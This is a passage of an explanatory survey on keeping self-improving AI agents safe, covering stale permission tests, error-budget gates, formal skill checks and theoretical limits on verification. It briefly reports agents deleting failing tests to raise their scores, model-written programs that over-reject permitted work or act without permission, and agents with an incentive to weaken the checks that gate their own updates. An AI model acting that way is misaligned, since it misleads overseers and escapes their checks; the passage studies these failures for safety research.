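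### Passing yesterday's tests

Even a good test can go out of date when an agent's environment changes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must check permission before every protected action. A faster version of the agent remembers the answer and checks again only when the user's access token gets a new version number. This version passes every test, but the service later introduces delegated permission, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the token. The faster version then acts without permission, while the original still works correctly because it checks every time.

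They had three language models, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, optimise small programs for tasks of this kind, producing 72 histories. After four generations, they introduced the new rule and tests for it. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs, 22 were now unsafe. Sonnet's programs tended to reject permitted work instead, and Qwen's remained correct.

What happened next depended on which programs had to pass the new tests:

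| Who must pass the new tests | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe on independently built tests, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program that the model edits next | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program that will run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A further experiment used the archive and selection code of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it had scored highly on the old tests, although each of those archives contained a correct program. After the researchers recalculated the scores, in all 48 histories the system chose programs that were correct on the original set of tests, but independently built tests found three of them unsafe.

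Rejecting bad updates isn't enough if the current program is already unsafe. If every proposed replacement is also unsafe, many gates would reject them all and leave the current program running. The researchers compared this rule with one that restores the original program, using 42 unsafe programs for each of two models. The gate rejected every replacement in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, the unsafe program kept running under the usual rule, and restoring the original made the case safe.

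The researchers designed these small tasks, and in most of them a correct original was available. When they introduced a change that made every stored program incorrect, the only safe option was to pause until the model wrote a new one.

A formal proof that the faster agent is safe would also have gone out of date, because it has to assume that withdrawing permission always changes the token's version number. Unlike a passing test, which does not show which assumptions it depends on, a proof has to include this assumption in its model, where an engineer could find it before changing the service.

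### Proofs for the skills that agents store

Some updates do have a precise specification, and several groups are trying to verify these. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, identifies the admission of skills to the library as the main bottleneck. Skills that agents write for themselves sometimes make later performance worse, and people can't review them as fast as agents write them. The survey suggests formal or partly formal checks for skills written in code, and tests for those written in ordinary language. *SkillSpec* (2026) likewise examines whether a skill is correct, whereas most earlier work measured how well agents perform with it.

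*SEVerA* (2026) applies Hoare-style conditions to agents that evolve. An agent may rewrite its program to perform better, but every version must satisfy a specification for all valid inputs. The approach is motivated partly by agents that sometimes delete failing tests when asked to repair code. A specification requiring the tests to remain would rule this out, even if deleting them raised the agent's score. Because language models are unreliable, SEVerA also attaches a formal contract to each model call, much like the cap of 70 on the heater's learned threshold.

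Metere's proposal leaves the language model unverified but assigns each skill one of four levels: unverified, declared, tested or formal. A person must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, and fewer as the level rises. The formal level requires a proof that the skill uses only the permissions it declares.

Part of that proof is an exhaustive search. With ten declared permissions, each tool call falls into one of eleven classes, one for each permission and one for everything else. A computer can check all 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls. The search covers only sequences up to the chosen length. Metere has released the software and demonstrated it on a sample skill, but that demonstration does not show that it works for a library that an agent extends every day.

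### Spending a 5% error budget

Most updates to an agent have no specification beyond better performance, and a useless update can look good on any finite test by chance. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of accepting each useless update. If an agent proposes 100 useless updates and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is about 99.4%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that an agent ever makes a false acceptance, which means adopting an update whose true average score is no higher than the current version's. The designer chooses an error budget for the agent's whole life and gives each test a share of it. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each test, even if the tests influence one another. If the shares add up to at most 5%, the lifetime risk is therefore also at most 5%.

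One of their schedules gives test number k a share equal to 5% divided by k(k + 1). Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares of the first k tests add up to 5% × k/(k + 1), which is always less than 5%.

| Test | Allowed error at this test | Budget used so far | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 14,700 |
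| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 4.995% | 25,200 |

The last column uses a formula from the paper to calculate a number of comparisons between the old and new versions that is enough to accept a true gain of five percentage points with 90% probability. Between the first test and the thousandth, the allowed error falls by a factor of 500,000, but the number of comparisons less than triples.

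The guarantee requires each test to use fresh random samples, drawn after the candidate is final. Each test uses up its share of the allowed error probability, even if the candidate fails, and restarting the program must not reset the total. The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator, the data or the record of how much error probability has been used.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier, using the shares in the first two rows of the table. The gate accepted an update that raised accuracy by about 12 points. It rejected the next update, which had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on 25,000 fresh comparisons.

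In a simulation of 2,000 sequences of updates, a gate with only a quick screening test made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the sequences. The budgeted gate made none but needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test at each step also made none, needed fewer comparisons than the budgeted gate, and ended with a slightly better score, but the bad case that the budget protects against did not occur in this simulation.

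This is a much weaker guarantee than a proof of safety. It allows a 5% chance of error, and it concerns only the average score on a particular kind of task. Suppose an update to the heater saves energy but boils the tank once in every 100,000 runs. There is about a 78% chance that the tank will never boil in 25,000 comparisons. Even if it does, the average score may still favour the update.

### Finite risk and endless updates

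Tightening the allowance at every step might eventually stop the agent from accepting any updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can avoid this. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts update n if the update is unsafe, and uₙ the chance that it does so if the update is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays bounded, and the sum of the uₙ to be infinite, so that useful updates never end.

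The theorem concerns gates that classify each update by measured features. It assumes that any set of features a safe update might show could also come from an unsafe one, along with a technical condition on how strongly the features can favour safety. Under these assumptions, **if δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some constants c and p, with p above 1, then the sum of the uₙ is finite.**

The idea is simplest when that strength has a fixed limit. Suppose no observation is ever more than 1,000 times as likely from a safe update as from an unsafe one. Then uₙ is at most 1,000 × δₙ, so if the δₙ have a finite sum, the uₙ do too. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to extend this to evidence that is occasionally much stronger. The result is:

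**uₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ, where β = (α − 1)/α.**

Here α is a number above 1, and C is a constant that depends on α and the two feature distributions. C is finite if the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of the difference between the distributions, is finite. The theorem requires this divergence to be finite for some α above p/(p − 1).

Take an error rate of 1/n², so p is 2 and α must be above 2. Start at n = 2, because at n = 1 the rate would be 100%. The conditions work out as follows:

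- The rates 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.64, so the risk is bounded. Even if every update were unsafe, a gate with independent errors would have a 50% chance of never accepting one.
- Choose α = 3, which makes β equal to 2/3. Then uₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and these terms add up to about 2.6 × C.
- If the gate measures a single number whose values form two bell curves, one standard deviation apart, C is about 2.7. The total is then at most about 7.

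So even if every proposal were safe, this gate would accept only about seven of them, on average, over an unlimited lifetime. Setting α = 2 would not have been enough for the proof, because the bound would then be C/n, whose sum over all n is infinite.

The theorem does not cover every way of keeping total risk finite. Error rates of 1/(n ln² n) also have a finite sum but shrink more slowly, and Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier might then satisfy both requirements. A separate result limits how many safe updates a classifier can accept on average from any finite sequence of proposals. With the same bell curves, a million proposals and error rates that add up to 1, the best classifier accepts at most 87, while a sound verifier that recognises half of all safe updates would accept 500,000.

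### A ball of safe programs

Scrivens's example of such a verifier starts from a program already proved safe. Suppose its behaviour stays at least a distance m from anything dangerous, and changes by at most L for each unit of change in its parameters. Then any program whose parameters differ from the original's by less than m/L is also safe.

The heater starts with a threshold of 60, which keeps the water below 70 degrees and leaves a margin of 10. Raising the threshold by one degree raises the highest possible temperature by at most one degree, so L is 1. The verifier accepts every threshold between 50 and 70. It never accepts an unsafe threshold, but it rejects 40, which is safe.

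Scrivens counts this as unlimited usefulness because the verifier accepts a fixed share of safe proposals forever. But the count includes every safe update, whether or not it improves anything. Once the heater's threshold reaches the best value between 50 and 70, further updates can only move the threshold within that range. To move it outside the range, someone would have to prove a new starting point safe.

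Classifying and proving are also not sharply distinct, since the distance check is itself a yes-or-no rule based on a measured feature. The theorem does not apply to this check because no unsafe program lies within the distance, which makes its assumption of overlap false there. Escaping the theorem depends on having information that separates some safe updates from all unsafe ones, and a proof is one way to obtain it.

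Collecting more evidence can also separate them, at least approximately. The Statistical Gödel Machine's allowed errors also shrink roughly like 1/n², yet with enough comparisons its gate accepts a five-point gain 90% of the time at every test. This doesn't contradict Scrivens's theorem, which assumes that the distributions of evidence stay the same, because the gate collects more evidence each time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence at each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of acceptances by their gate is finite too.

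Scrivens tried the distance check on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if it did not double a standard measure of the model's prediction error. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the estimate by five for caution, so the check did not prove safety. Scrivens also reports calculated values of L for up to 17,408 parameters. These do give a proof, but it covers only the chosen measure and the situations that the engineer listed.

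### Keeping the family of programs small

An agent that tries enough different designs will find one that fits its test data by luck. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when test results remain reliable. It considers the reachable family, which is the set of all predictors that the agent's self-modification rules could lead it to use.

They measure the family's size by its VC dimension, the largest number of data points that it can label in every possible way. For instance, a rule might label a temperature reading "safe" or "unsafe" according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 9 can reproduce any labels on ten different readings, even random ones. A perfect score on those ten readings is therefore no evidence that the rule works on others.

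The main theorem is that an agent can learn reliably from a limited amount of data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of its reachable family is finite. If the agent can raise the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves the fit, no amount of data is enough for every source. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because a family with a single fixed rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move between infinitely many such families may be able to fit anything.

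To stay within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose two checks on every update. The new version must belong to a family of limited size that was fixed before anyone looked at the test data, and its measured error must be lower than the old version's by more than chance could explain. Suppose the test set is large enough that every measured error rate in the family is within 2 points of the truth. A measured improvement of 5 points then guarantees a real one of at least 1 point, since the old measurement could be 2 points too high and the new one 2 points too low. If the error starts at 30%, at most 30 such updates can pass, because the error can't fall below zero.

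A finite VC dimension can still be too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The programs that fit in a gigabyte form a finite family, so they meet the theorem's condition, but the upper bound on their VC dimension is about eight billion. The results also assume that future data come from the same source as the test data, which was not true when the permission rules changed.

Most importantly, the theorem addresses whether an agent learns reliably, meaning that its measured error predicts its future error, but not whether the agent is safe. For example, an agent that accurately predicts which passwords will open other people's accounts could satisfy every condition of the theorem.

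The guarantee also fails if the agent can rewrite the two checks. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent optimizing for a better score may have an incentive to weaken them. They suggest keeping the checks fixed, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the checks to preserve the limit on the family. They do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the checks.
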